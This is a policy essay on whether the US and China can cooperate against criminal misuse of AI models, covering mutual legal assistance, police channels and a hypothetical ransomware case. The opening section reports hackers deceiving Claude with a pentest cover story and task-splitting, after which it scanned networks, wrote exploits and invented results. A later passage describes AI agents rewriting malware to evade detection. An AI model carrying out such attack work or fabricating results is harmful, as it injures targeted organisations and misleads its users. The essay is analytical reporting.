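In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

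The hackers chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences. Their software broke each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own. Claude scanned networks, wrote code to exploit the flaws it found, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People approved the main stages. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Only a handful of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work.

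Over the next ten days Anthropic banned the accounts, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It did not explain in its report how it had traced the group to the Chinese state. There can be good reasons to keep such evidence private, but leaving it out made the accusation easy to deny. On 14 November Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, claimed not to know the details and dismissed accusations of this kind as groundless (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). Lin added that China opposes hacking and fights it according to law.

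The ministry had responded similarly that March, when the United States accused twelve Chinese nationals of hacking. Wang (2025) reported in the China Daily article *China rejects US hacking accusation, calls out hypocrisy* that Lin called the United States the world's largest "empire of hackers".

China makes its own accusations about AI. In March 2026, a journalist asked China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs about reports that the Pentagon was talking to AI companies about automated reconnaissance of Chinese power grids. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied that Washington asks technology companies to serve its military aims directly (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). By August, Chinese officials believed that Anthropic's Mythos model could serve as an offensive weapon, according to The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as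 weapons ahead of Xi's visit*. An official who believes this will not treat an Anthropic report about Chinese state hackers as a safety notice from a neutral company.

American companies found more state-linked misuse in 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user tied to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without its help. Other status reports referred to at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and locally run copies of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. The posts that OpenAI could find had almost no audience.

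Russia's spies use American models too. Anthropic links one group to Russian espionage and identified more than twenty organisations in its plans and operations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Whenever a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it.

A provider can ban such users and warn their victims. Reporting the users to their own government would accomplish little and might show its hackers how the provider had caught them.

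### The Brookings and Tsinghua essays

The usual proposal is for rival countries to cooperate only against non-state actors and leave out governments' own operations. Four participants in an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI, run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University since 2019, debated that idea in a set of short essays.

In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan argues that cheap, capable models let small groups do harm that once took a large organisation or an army, so the two leading AI powers have a common interest in stopping them. Chan also notes that the two countries have cooperated before, to a limited degree, against terrorism, cybercrime and drugs. Chan lists deepfakes and misinformation among the dangers, but the essay's proposed safety guidelines name only cyber, chemical and biological uses. Leaving out deepfakes and misinformation is sensible, given how differently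 the two countries treat political speech.

Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese participants, agrees that cooperation is feasible and sets three conditions. It should address specific dangerous uses, such as AI-assisted break-ins, without requiring agreement on political values. It should grow in small, separate steps, such as parallel safety rules or limited exchanges between regulators, so that each side can test the other at little risk. And it should not hold back legitimate development, especially in poorer countries.

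The first two conditions fit easily with Chan's proposals. The condition about development is more likely to cause trouble, because Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models in China. The Standard reported that Chinese officials questioned why Anthropic had denied China access to Mythos for normal purposes. Qi does not mention that dispute, but a Chinese negotiator could use the development condition to ask for wider access in return for help against criminals.

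Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings supports Chan's proposals but doubts they will be enough. Inspectors can look for the large, distinctive sites that nuclear programmes need, whereas a computer or a biology laboratory looks much like any other. Countries have never agreed on how to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. O'Hanlon thinks safeguards will work only if the major powers act with a shared purpose, and even suggests that China and Taiwan should find a way to live together.

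Cooperation against criminals might never begin if it had to wait for a settlement over Taiwan. The UN cybercrime convention supports Qi's view that narrow work can go ahead despite a larger dispute. O'Hanlon's point about visibility is stronger, though hosted models weaken it a little. Anthropic learned about the chikungunya project because someone asked Claude for help, so no inspector had to find the laboratory. Anthropic would have had no such warning if that person had used a downloaded model.

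Zheng Lefeng, also writing from the Chinese side, calls US–China cooperation necessary but far from sufficient. Efforts to keep nuclear weapons from terrorists relied on controlling scarce materials, on making each government responsible for people and firms in its territory, and on a shared belief that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. AI has no comparable scarce material for governments to control, and models spread commercially. To keep people from getting around safety rules by going through other countries, Zheng wants the two powers to agree on "red lines" and then take them to other governments and the United Nations.

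The strength of this objection depends on what the two countries are trying to do. A deal between them could do much to keep a ransomware gang off the best hosted models. To arrest the gang, they need help from the country where it lives, which may be a third country.

### Whether "non-state actors only" is a workable boundary

None of the four essays deals with hackers who work for a government. Qi warns against simply dividing state from non-state actors, but mainly because companies, researchers and open-source tools connect the two. A provider that tried to apply this division would soon encounter people who belong to both groups.

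Some of the people who misuse AI are contractors. OpenAI concluded that the data-centre campaign was probably the work of a private Chinese technology company serving provincial governments. Anthropic suspected contractors behind two Chinese surveillance operations, with medium confidence in one case and low confidence in the other. If cooperation depended on telling contractors from government employees, a company would have to guess before deciding whether to send a warning. Sophistication used to be a clue to who was responsible, because only governments had the resources for large, sophisticated operations. Anthropic no longer considers it a reliable sign, because it now finds criminals, lone activists and state services running similar campaigns with similar AI tools.

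Other people work for themselves at some times and for a state at others. The clearest example is the Changsha group, which carried out break-ins at home and scouting abroad, although Anthropic did not establish that anyone in government had given it orders. A government may well forgive crimes at home by hackers who are useful abroad. It could also use a foreign company's report to recruit the people named in it instead of arresting them.

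The two countries also disagree about who counts as a terrorist. Anthropic banned an operation aligned with the Chinese government that used Claude to profile members of Uyghur armed units in Syria and to recruit informants with access to them. China designates the units as terrorist groups, so a Chinese official could defend the work as counterterrorism against non-state actors. But the fighters had recently joined Syria's new army, which makes them a state's soldiers. The operation also watched Uyghur journalists in exile. Under an agreement to help each other against "terrorists," Beijing would have grounds to ask for information about all of these people, and Washington would have grounds to refuse.

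"Non-state actors only" is therefore useful as a political promise, because neither government would join if it thought it was expected to hand over its own spies, but it is a poor rule for sorting cases. In practice, the two sides could define the scope by what someone did and to whom, such as locking a hospital's files or stealing from a bank's customers. A provider can usually establish those facts long before it knows whom the hacker works for. Each side could also keep the right to withhold any case without giving a reason. Both governments could use that right to shield useful criminals, but they can do so already, and the cybercrime treaties' exception for essential interests allows much the same thing.

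The safest cases to start with are those of gangs in third countries that attack both Americans and Chinese, because neither government is likely to employ them. When the culprits live in one of the two countries, a provider can still warn the victim and leave identifying the culprits for later. For example, Anthropic could tell a Chinese retailer that hackers in Changsha had broken into its systems, without saying which foreign ministries the same hackers had been scouting.

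## Asking for evidence through the courts and justice ministries

Police who need records from a company in another country normally have to ask that country's government for them, through a procedure called mutual legal assistance. This can help to convict a criminal, but it takes months, which is far too slow to interrupt a crime in progress. Requests between the United States and China often produce nothing.

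### How a request travels

Suppose detectives in Zhejiang are investigating the invented gang's attack on the car-parts manufacturer. They learn about the gang's accounts with the American provider and want the conversations. They have no authority over an American company, so they write a request setting out the facts of the case, the suspected crime and the records they want. The request needs an English translation.

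Many requests fail because of faults they had when they were sent. The Council of Europe's *T-CY assessment report* (2014), which drew on replies from about forty countries, found that requests were often incomplete, too broad, or did not meet the other country's legal requirements. Translation was also a major problem because it was slow, expensive and often poor.

The detectives' request to the United States must go through China's Ministry of Justice, the country's "central authority" for exchanging such requests with foreign governments. The ministry sends it to the American central authority, an office in the Department of Justice. Access Now, a digital rights group, describes the same path for South African police who want records from Google. Their justice department asks the American one, which checks that the request complies with American privacy protections.

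The American office can refuse at this point if the conduct is not a crime in both countries or if helping would harm an essential interest. Some countries also turn down cases that look minor or would take too much work.

If the office approves the request, an American prosecutor has to take it to court. In 2013 the President's Review Group, a panel that President Obama appointed to examine US surveillance, reported that the Justice Department forwarded each request to federal prosecutors in the district where the records were held. Those prosecutors reviewed it again and fitted it in among their own cases. To get the content of messages, they typically had to show a judge probable cause, meaning good grounds to believe that someone had committed a crime. Chinese detectives may never have had to meet that standard at home. If their request falls short, the Americans have to send their questions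 back through both ministries.

The judge's order then goes to the company, which may tell the user about it. Countries that replied to the Council of Europe warned that most internet companies had a policy of doing so, and suggested asking the court to forbid it. The company sends whatever records it still has to the Justice Department, which passes them to Beijing, which passes them to Zhejiang. By then six organisations have handled the request, and it could easily have taken a year even if none of them was hostile.

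### How long it takes

The best-known measurements of how long countries take to answer formal requests for evidence are more than ten years old. For a draft UN study in 2013, governments reported that requests took months to answer. That year, the President's Review Group estimated that the United States took about ten months on average, and sometimes considerably longer. It blamed the Justice Department for underfunding the responsible office while the number of requests grew. In 2014, the Council of Europe found that requests typically took six to 24 months, and that police abandoned many of them, along with the investigations that depended on them.

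These figures are old, and they were always rough. The Council of Europe noted that detailed statistics did not exist and that most countries could not say how many requests they handled. Since then, reforms may have shortened the wait, or the growth in electronic evidence may have lengthened it.

The newest evidence covers complaints about the process rather than how many months it takes. Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026) describes the experience of judges and prosecutors in the European Union in 2024. Asked for their three main problems with requests to countries outside the EU, 73 percent named the length of the procedure, and 38 percent said that they did not get timely answers even in urgent cases. Only 6 percent mentioned American free-speech law, so delays were a far more common complaint than a clash of values. A Chinese prosecutor might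 well face the free-speech problem more often.

Delay matters more for electronic evidence than for most other kinds, because companies delete it. In the same survey, 41 percent of respondents had requested data from a foreign company and found it was already gone. Another 43 percent had made no such requests that year, so this had happened to about seven in ten of those who made one. Most of the people affected said the loss delayed the case or significantly affected its outcome. The survey had only 63 responses, all from volunteers, so the percentages are rough.

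Countries that trust each other's courts can obtain evidence much faster. On 18 August 2026, new EU rules took effect that let authorities in one member country send an order straight to a company in another, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *The EU's e-Evidence Package Takes Effect Today* explains. The company has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency. If companies can meet those deadlines, most of the ten months in the older procedure is time that governments spend checking and forwarding each other's papers. China and the United States could cut some of that time, but EU members can skip the checks because they share a body of law and a supreme court to interpret it.

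### Saving the records first

The Budapest Convention partly solves the problem of deletion by allowing requests to preserve data. Every member must have a contact point available at all hours, and an investigator abroad can ask it to have a company save a copy of particular records.

Preserving records is quicker because the company discloses nothing. No one has to decide yet whether the foreign police should see the records, and if the request is refused, the company can delete the copy. In the United States, an agency can require an internet provider to keep records for 90 days without going to a judge, and can renew the request. The convention and the UN treaty both set a minimum of sixty days. The police only have to send the formal request within that period, and the data must then be kept until the country receiving it has decided.

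The network's contact points answer quickly. According to the Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points*, 24 countries replied within 15 minutes to a test message on 19 February 2024, 62 replied within a day, and all 68 had replied after 30 hours. Replying to a test is easier than finding the right company and getting it to act, so a real request would take at least this long. The network also does little to speed up the formal requests that follow, so a country can have a gang's records saved within a day and still wait a year to read them. In 2014 the Council of Europe thought that the contact points' role in formal requests was too limited.

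China and Russia are outside this network because they never joined the convention. The UN treaty provides for a similar network but has not taken effect. For now, an American investigator who wants a Chinese provider to save its records needs another contact in Beijing who is willing to arrange it.

### The agreement between the United States and China

The two countries have their own treaty for exchanging evidence, a mutual legal assistance agreement signed on 19 June 2000. It obliges each to help with the other's criminal cases, including by providing records, as far as its own law permits.

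Some of the best public evidence on how this works comes from a court case involving three Chinese banks. American investigators believed that a Chinese front company had used the banks to move money for North Korea, in breach of sanctions meant to hold back its nuclear weapons programme. In December 2017 the US government demanded records directly from the banks, which it did not suspect of any crime. The banks replied that Chinese law let them release the records only through the agreement. The government then had to explain to a judge why it had not used the agreement.

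It explained that asking would be futile. A Justice Department official stated that the United States had made fifty requests to China for bank records in about ten years. China sent no relevant records in response to 35 of them, and the department considered most of the responses to the other 15 late or inadequate. Of the ten requests from the most recent two years, China had answered at most one.

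The department had an interest in making the agreement look useless, and its figures cover only bank records. They also leave out how well the United States answered Chinese requests, which matters because its own panel had called the American system slow and underfunded. China's Ministry of Justice wrote to the judge that it had helped the United States in many cases and would promptly handle a request in this one. The American side admitted that China had sometimes provided bank records that satisfied its prosecutors, and it cited no earlier case in which the ministry had broken such a promise. But it never sent the request, so the ministry's promise was not tested.

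Even allowing for all this, 35 failures out of 50 is a bad record. North Korea's involvement explains part of it, since China had objected to the sanctions on the front company. Beijing would find it much easier to help with a case against a ransomware gang that attacks Chinese factories as well as American hospitals, but there is little public evidence on how China handles such requests.

The government won. In 2019 the judge held the banks in contempt and fined each $50,000 a day, suspended while they appealed, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the ruling. American prosecutors could try the same with a Chinese AI provider, but they would face two difficulties. First, the company would need a connection to the United States. Two of the banks had American branches, and the third held accounts at American banks. Second, the judges gave great weight to the danger from North Korea's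 nuclear weapons. In an ordinary criminal case in 1987, the same appeals court had refused to make a bank break the secrecy law of the country where it kept its records. An attack on a hospital group is more serious than most crimes but much less serious than a nuclear weapons programme, so the result would be hard to predict.

Such an order also makes the company choose which country's law to break. A government that wants Chinese providers to report misuse voluntarily would be unwise to use these orders often.

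### What companies may give to foreign police

During the bank dispute, China made it harder for companies to answer foreign investigators. Its law on international criminal judicial assistance took effect on 26 October 2018, a few weeks before the US government asked the judge to enforce its demands. Article 4 forbids any organisation in China to give evidence to a foreign country for a criminal case without official approval. Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, widened the ban to any data stored in China that a foreign court or law enforcement agency requests. For a serious breach, regulators can fine a company up to five million yuan (roughly $700,000) and shut down its business.

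A Chinese AI provider therefore cannot lawfully answer an e-mail from the FBI about the gang, even if its managers want to. Whether it could warn an American provider depends mainly on other data laws.

America's Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids internet companies to give foreign police the content of customers' messages without an American court order. But companies may choose to hand over other records, such as a customer's name, payment details and log-in times. European police rely on this heavily. Europol and Eurojust counted 303,289 requests for data to eight large online companies in 2024, about three and a half times as many as in 2018, and 76 percent succeeded. Congress wrote the act with e-mail and data storage in mind, so it's unclear how far the act protects a conversation with a chatbot. A cautious provider would probably insist on a court order anyway.

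Chinese police could in theory ask American AI providers for the same kinds of records, but the providers would be free to refuse and have reasons to. Anthropic, for example, caught Chinese police using Claude to track a dissident, so it would have to consider whether a request about an alleged fraudster was really about a protester.

The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018, lets a country that signs an agreement with the United States send its orders for data directly to American companies instead of going through the justice ministries. Britain and Australia have signed such agreements. The US attorney general must first certify that the country's law protects privacy and civil liberties, and any attorney general seems very unlikely to certify that about China. The act also confirms that American warrants cover data that American companies store abroad, but this doesn't help an investigator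 whose evidence is held by a Chinese company.

### The gang case by the calendar

Now suppose the FBI is investigating the attack on the Ohio hospital group and finds signs on the damaged computers that the gang used the Chinese provider's model. The dates below are invented. They assume that China answers in ten months, the American average in 2013. This is a generous assumption given China's record with bank documents.

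| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The American provider closes the gang's accounts and keeps the conversations |
| 2 March | The gang opens accounts with the Chinese provider |
| 15 March | The gang locks the hospital group's files in Ohio |
| 24 March | The gang locks the manufacturer's files in Zhejiang |
| 5 April | The Chinese provider closes the accounts, and the gang switches to a downloaded model |
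| 26 April | The US Justice Department sends a request to China's Ministry of Justice |
| 26 February 2028 | The records reach the FBI |

Six weeks is quick for an investigation, a formal request and a translation. But even if Beijing had answered the same day, the gang would have been gone from the Chinese provider for three weeks. By the time the records arrive, the gang has been running its own copy of a model for almost eleven months.

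Records are much more likely to survive until a request arrives if the provider noticed the misuse. Providers decide how long to keep conversations and often change the period. In 2025, they commonly kept business customers' traffic for about thirty days, but Anthropic's policy allowed it to keep conversations for up to two years if its safety systems had flagged them. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require a provider that catches a user breaking the law to save the records and tell the authorities. In the gang's case both providers noticed, so the evidence probably survives. If the American provider keeps its copy for two years, a Chinese request sent on 26 April 2027 would have 22 months to reach it, which is long enough for all but the slowest requests in the Council of Europe's range.

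The result is different if the Chinese provider never noticed the gang, and the gang left on its own on 5 April. If the provider kept conversations for only thirty days, the last ones would be gone by 5 May, nine days after the American request went out. Chinese law requires companies to keep network logs, which can show where a user connected from, for at least six months. A company that kept them only that long could delete the last ones on 5 October, more than four months before the FBI got its answer.

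### Evidence for a trial

A prosecutor can tolerate a ten-month wait for evidence. Suppose that a member of the gang is arrested while on holiday in a country that extradites people to the United States. The trial may be a year or more away, so the evidence could still arrive in time. The Chinese provider's records of the conversations could show that the defendant chose the hospital as a target, and the payment records could tie the account to a real name.

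Formal requests are slower than the other routes, but courts are more likely to accept the evidence they produce. Police forces swap information between ten and fifty times as often as governments make formal requests, according to the Council of Europe, but in many countries they cannot use it at trial. Australia told the Council of Europe that its courts accept only material that came through a formal request. A Canadian respondent told Europol and Eurojust that the main difficulty with records obtained directly from a foreign company is getting a sworn statement that they are genuine. Among the judicial authorities outside the EU that answered the two agencies' survey, 95 percent still relied mainly on formal requests.

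American and Chinese prosecutors should therefore keep using the 2000 agreement for cases that are likely to reach a courtroom. A few successes with ransomware or child abuse cases would show whether its poor record is due to North Korea. Prosecutors may also need each other's records less than the procedure suggests. The Council of Europe recommends that a country that receives a foreign request or tip consider opening its own investigation, because its police can then collect the evidence under their own law and may be able to share it more easily.

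That would work in the gang's case, since there is a victim in each country. The police in Zhejiang can order the Chinese provider to hand over its records without waiting for Washington, and the FBI can get a warrant for the American provider's records. But the police in each country may not know that the gang used a provider there. The FBI learned about the Chinese accounts from computers in Ohio, and it could tell the Chinese police which provider to ask long before a formal request was ready.

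## Working through police and leaders' agreements

Police in rival countries can give each other a suspect's name or a tip about an account without a formal request, but they seldom do unless their leaders want them to. When leaders do, arrests can follow within months. The cooperation is easy to stop, and a war or a diplomatic quarrel often stops it.

### The Obama–Xi agreement of 2015

In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with stealing secrets from American companies. China responded by suspending a joint working group on hacking, according to the EastWest Institute's *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?* By the summer of 2015 the Obama administration was threatening sanctions on Chinese officials and companies. On 25 September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two presidents announced a new agreement.

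Each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" hacking that stole trade secrets to help its own companies. The promise did not cover ordinary spying, such as the theft of some 22 million people's records from the US government's personnel office, which American officials had blamed on China that summer.

The governments also promised to promptly answer each other's requests for help with hacking investigations. Ministers would meet twice a year to review the speed and quality of the answers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. The attorney general and the homeland security secretary led the American side, and China's delegation included officials from its police, intelligence and justice ministries.

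There was also a hotline, which officials could use to take a matter to someone more senior if one side's request stalled. The emptywheel blog post *Obama and Xi Set Up a Red Cyberphone* (2015) compared it to the Cold War line between Washington and Moscow, but its purpose was more modest.

The ministers met three times, the last in December 2016. The American homeland security secretary missed the second meeting because of the mass shooting in Orlando, but China sent senior officials. An Obama administration official said the second meeting had gone well, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*. In 2017 the Trump administration replaced these meetings with a new dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met once.

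The best-known data on whether China kept its promise about trade secrets comes from *Red Line Drawn*, a June 2016 report by the American security company FireEye. The company studied 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. It counted more than 70 break-ins in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. Only 13 of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe or Japan between late 2015 and mid-2016.

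However, the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents made their promises, so the agreement cannot have caused all of it. FireEye also credited political and military reforms in China, wide publicity about Chinese hacking, and "unprecedented action" by the US government. These causes are hard to separate. The company could also count only the break-ins it detected, and fewer, more careful hackers would have produced much the same figures. Will Glass, a FireEye analyst, told FCW (*Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says*, 2016) that China was "recalculating" how to use cyber espionage and had not necessarily given it up.

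American officials soon decided that China was breaking its promise. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that the Chinese government was still backing break-ins at American companies for commercial gain. That December prosecutors charged two hackers whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers allegedly broke into firms that manage other companies' computer systems and used that access to reach the firms' clients. The deputy attorney general, Rod Rosenstein, said the hacking violated the 2015 agreement. China denied the charges. By then the two countries were in a trade war and the ministers' meetings had lapsed.

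At best, then, the agreement prolonged a quiet spell that had already begun. It was also unusual because each government was mainly promising to restrain its own hackers. An arrangement on AI misuse would depend much more on the second promise, to answer requests for help, and FireEye's figures cannot show whether either government kept it. China's poor record with formal requests for bank records is discouraging, though those requests were about money rather than hacking.

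### The arrest of the REvil gang

Joe Biden tried something similar with Vladimir Putin. In May 2021 a ransomware attack by criminals thought to be in Russia shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American east coast. When the presidents met in Geneva that June, Biden gave Putin a list of sixteen kinds of critical infrastructure that hackers should leave alone. They agreed that experts from both governments would discuss the problem.

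Two weeks later the Russian-speaking ransomware gang REvil attacked up to 1,500 businesses through software made by Kaseya, which the businesses used. Biden called Putin to demand action, and American officials used the experts' talks to pass on information about particular criminals.

On 14 January 2022 Russia's security service, the FSB, announced that it had raided the homes of fourteen suspected members of REvil at America's request. An American official said that one of those arrested was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack. The arrests came seven months after the summit, which is less time than many formal requests for evidence take. Russian troops were already massing on Ukraine's border, and many observers suspected that Putin was showing Washington what cooperation it could lose.

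Russia invaded Ukraine less than six weeks after arresting the REvil suspects, and the United States and Russia stopped cooperating on the case. Eight of the suspects were still in custody. SecurityWeek later recalled that there was some doubt about whether they would face trial, particularly after new malware samples suggested that REvil might be coming back.

Russian courts eventually convicted all eight. In October 2024 a military court in St Petersburg sentenced four of them to between four and a half and six years in prison. *Four REvil Ransomware members sentenced for hacking and money laundering* (Paganini, 2024) lists their offences as illegal payment handling and, for two of the men, using and distributing malware. In June 2025 another court sentenced the remaining four to five years each and released them immediately, according to CyberScoop's *Russian court releases several REvil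 ransomware gang members*. They had spent nearly three and a half years in detention awaiting trial, and Russian law counts each of those days as a day and a half in an ordinary prison colony.

These were real punishments, which were rare for Russian hackers whose victims were mostly American, but they were light. By comparison, an American court sentenced Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian who carried out the Kaseya attack for REvil, to more than thirteen years after he crossed into Poland and police arrested him there. The Russian courts may have gone no further than payment fraud and malware because most of the evidence of extortion was in the United States, and nobody was sending it after the invasion.

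The FSB evidently had little trouble finding the gang. Russia could have made the arrests much earlier, and it could do the same to other gangs now. It had no reason to act sooner because REvil did Russia little harm. The arrests were a favour to Washington, and Russia had no reason to continue such favours once the two countries had fallen out. Anyone who gets a rival to make such arrests would be wise to send the evidence for the trial immediately, since the trial may come years after the goodwill has gone.

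### Scam compounds and the Prince Group

China has much more reason of its own to act against online fraud. In Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos, criminal groups run guarded compounds where hundreds or thousands of workers cheat people over the internet, including both Chinese and Americans. Traffickers lured many of the workers with false job offers and hold them by force. A worker typically spends weeks winning a stranger's affection or trust, then persuades the stranger to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment.

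For years China and the United States pursued Southeast Asian scam centers separately. Beginning in 2023, when China's relations with Washington were poor, Chinese police worked with the authorities in Myanmar to bring back tens of thousands of suspects. The United States has tended to target the centers' money and websites. The Justice Department's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* reports charges against two Chinese nationals, a freeze on $700 million in cryptocurrency, and the seizure of 503 scam websites.

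The largest case shows how much this parallel work can achieve and how awkwardly it can end. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the Chinese-born chairman of the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, with running compounds that used forced labour. They also sought to confiscate about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth some $15 billion. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions on the group, which denied the accusations. Chen remained free until January 2026, when Cambodian police arrested him and, at China's request, sent him to China instead of the United States.

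China therefore held Chen, and American prosecutors could not try him unless Beijing handed him over. The United States held the bitcoin, so Chinese fraud victims who wanted compensation would have to go to an American court. The two governments were also quarrelling over the bitcoin. In November 2025 a Chinese state cybersecurity agency had suggested that American government hackers stole it in 2020. Even so, Chen lost his fortune and his freedom within three months, without Washington and Beijing having to agree on anything.

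### The raids in Dubai

Three months after Chen's arrest, American and Chinese police took part in the same operation. The case began in 2025, when Americans who had lost millions of dollars complained to the FBI. Agents traced the fraud to Dubai using financial and cryptocurrency records and information from Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, according to The Record's *US, China partner on scam center takedown in Dubai*.

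In April 2026 Dubai's police led raids with the FBI and Chinese police on nine scam centres belonging to three gangs. Emirates247's *Dubai Police bust international fraud network in joint operation* (2026) reported that most of the people arrested came from Southeast Asia. Prosecutors in San Diego charged four people with running the centres, and Dubai's police had caught three of the defendants in the case. China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the country's police, called it the first such operation by the three countries.

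All three governments announced 276 arrests. By August the FBI was reporting 300 arrests, $300 million seized and thousands of trafficked workers freed (Winter, 2026, *Exclusive-Under Patel, FBI forges unprecedented law enforcement ties with China, Russia*, Reuters). The higher figures may include later work, but police forces like to report large totals. The number of arrests also does not show whether the gangs are now robbing fewer people.

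Carrying out the operation in Dubai made it much easier. The local police had full authority to make arrests and were willing to use it, so neither the United States nor China had to let the other's officers make arrests on its soil. The suspects were also ordinary criminals, mostly from third countries, and neither government had any reason to protect them.

### Regular contact between the FBI and Chinese police

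The Dubai raids were part of a wider arrangement. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, told Winter that the bureau and the Chinese ministry had set up working groups on online fraud, violent crimes against children, drugs, and fugitives. Chinese officers visit the United States one month and FBI agents go to China the next. Patel said they speak daily between visits.

In some of this work, one side supplies information and the other acts on it at home. According to an internal FBI memo, cooperation with the ministry led to operations against Chinese pharmaceutical companies in 2026. Nine people were arrested as a result, and two chemical plants closed. The two countries have also handed over fugitives without an extradition treaty. According to Xinhua's *China-U.S. law enforcement cooperation yields tangible results* (2026), the United States gave China two suspects, one wanted over drugs and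 the other over the kidnap and murder of Chinese citizens abroad. China sent back one person wanted in the United States for violent crimes.

Most of these claims come from Patel or the two governments, all of whom want the arrangement to look good. But the claims are specific, and the American and Chinese accounts of the Dubai arrests and the fugitives broadly match.

Former American officials worry about spying. Jeff Crocker, who retired from the FBI in 2024, told Winter that visits to FBI buildings would be "great cover" for Chinese agents. Patel replied that the bureau vets its visitors and takes countermeasures against spying whenever foreigners visit. In a case about AI misuse, the two sides could avoid most of this risk by sending tips about accounts in short messages instead of visiting each other.

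A harder problem is that the FBI's partner ministry also polices dissent. In April 2023 American prosecutors charged 34 of the ministry's officers with using fake social media accounts to harass Chinese dissidents in the United States. Anthropic has since caught Chinese police using Claude to track critics abroad. An FBI agent who shares a suspect's contacts in a fraud case cannot be sure that the ministry will use them only for that case. The FBI therefore has good reason to send only what a case needs and to limit cooperation to crimes like those the working groups cover.

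The arrangement could also disappear quickly. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, China suspended cooperation with the United States on drugs, cross-border crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants. Talks on drugs resumed only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University in Shanghai told the state-run Global Times, in *“前所未有”！涉及中国，FBI局长最新表态* (2026), that police cooperation rises and falls with relations between the two countries. In Wu's view, it has now recovered and grown from swapping information to limited joint operations, because Washington has realised it needs China's help with some crimes.

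Patel has also described months of work with Russia against violent criminal networks, and the FBI had tentatively planned for him to visit in October 2026. That month the bureau denied a report by the news channel MS NOW that he was there, according to *FBI Rips MS NOW Over Kash Patel Russia Report* (Bryant, 2026). Moscow can more easily cooperate against violent criminals than against hackers, some of whom work for its intelligence services.

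### What INTERPOL can add

The United States, China and Russia all belong to INTERPOL, the international police organisation, so a basic link between their police forces remains even when their leaders are not speaking. INTERPOL runs a secure messaging network and shared databases for its 196 member countries, but it has no officers who can arrest anyone. It also circulates "red notices", which are requests to police everywhere to find a wanted person and hold them until a country can request extradition. Each country decides how to respond to a notice. American police, for example, cannot arrest someone based on a red notice alone.

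INTERPOL also coordinates operations in which each country acts at home on shared leads. In a 2024 operation involving 95 countries, police in Hong Kong took more than a thousand servers offline. These operations require little direct cooperation between rivals, because INTERPOL distributes the leads and no country has to plan a raid with an adversary.

The best-known danger is that governments use notices to pursue their critics. INTERPOL's constitution bars it from political, military, religious or racial matters, but a government can get around this by accusing a critic of an ordinary crime. Russia repeatedly sought the arrest on fraud and tax evasion charges of Bill Browder, an investor who campaigned for sanctions on Russian officials, and INTERPOL rejected its requests. China had a red notice on Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur activist living in Germany, for about two decades before INTERPOL deleted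 it in 2018.

INTERPOL has tightened its checks. Since 2016 a special team has reviewed red notices before they go out, and an independent commission can delete records that break the rules. Countries can send each other wanted-person alerts directly, with less scrutiny, but after Russia invaded Ukraine, INTERPOL made it route its alerts through headquarters. These checks catch some abuse, but reviewers in France struggle to tell a real fraud charge from an invented one when all the evidence is in Moscow or Beijing. An AI provider that receives a foreign notice about one of its users should therefore look at what the user did with the model before closing the account.

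### Trying these routes on the gang

The invented gang meets some of the conditions that helped in the other cases. It has victims in both countries, so each government would be protecting its own people and not just helping the other. Neither government has any use for the gang's members. But ransomware is not one of the four subjects that the FBI and the Chinese police have agreed to work on. The fraud group might be able to cover it, since both crimes take money from victims online, but it would be simpler for the two governments to add ransomware to the list.

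If they did, police contact could save a lot of time. Suppose the FBI finds traces of the Chinese provider's model on the Ohio hospital group's computers on 26 March 2027, and an agent tells a Chinese counterpart the same day. The Chinese police order the provider to keep the records and watch the accounts, ten days before the gang switches to a downloaded model. A formal request would not have left Washington until 26 April. The FBI would still need one to show the conversations to a jury.

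Arresting the gang would be harder, because its members live in a third country whose police ignore them. The Dubai raids worked because the local police wanted to help. Cambodia is a more useful comparison, since Chen did business there openly for years before it gave him up under pressure from both the United States and China. A small country that depends on Chinese investment and American banks might give up the gang under similar pressure. Russia would be much more difficult to persuade, especially while the war in Ukraine continues. The best the two countries could do there might be to seek a red notice and hope that one of the hackers travels to a country willing to make the arrest.

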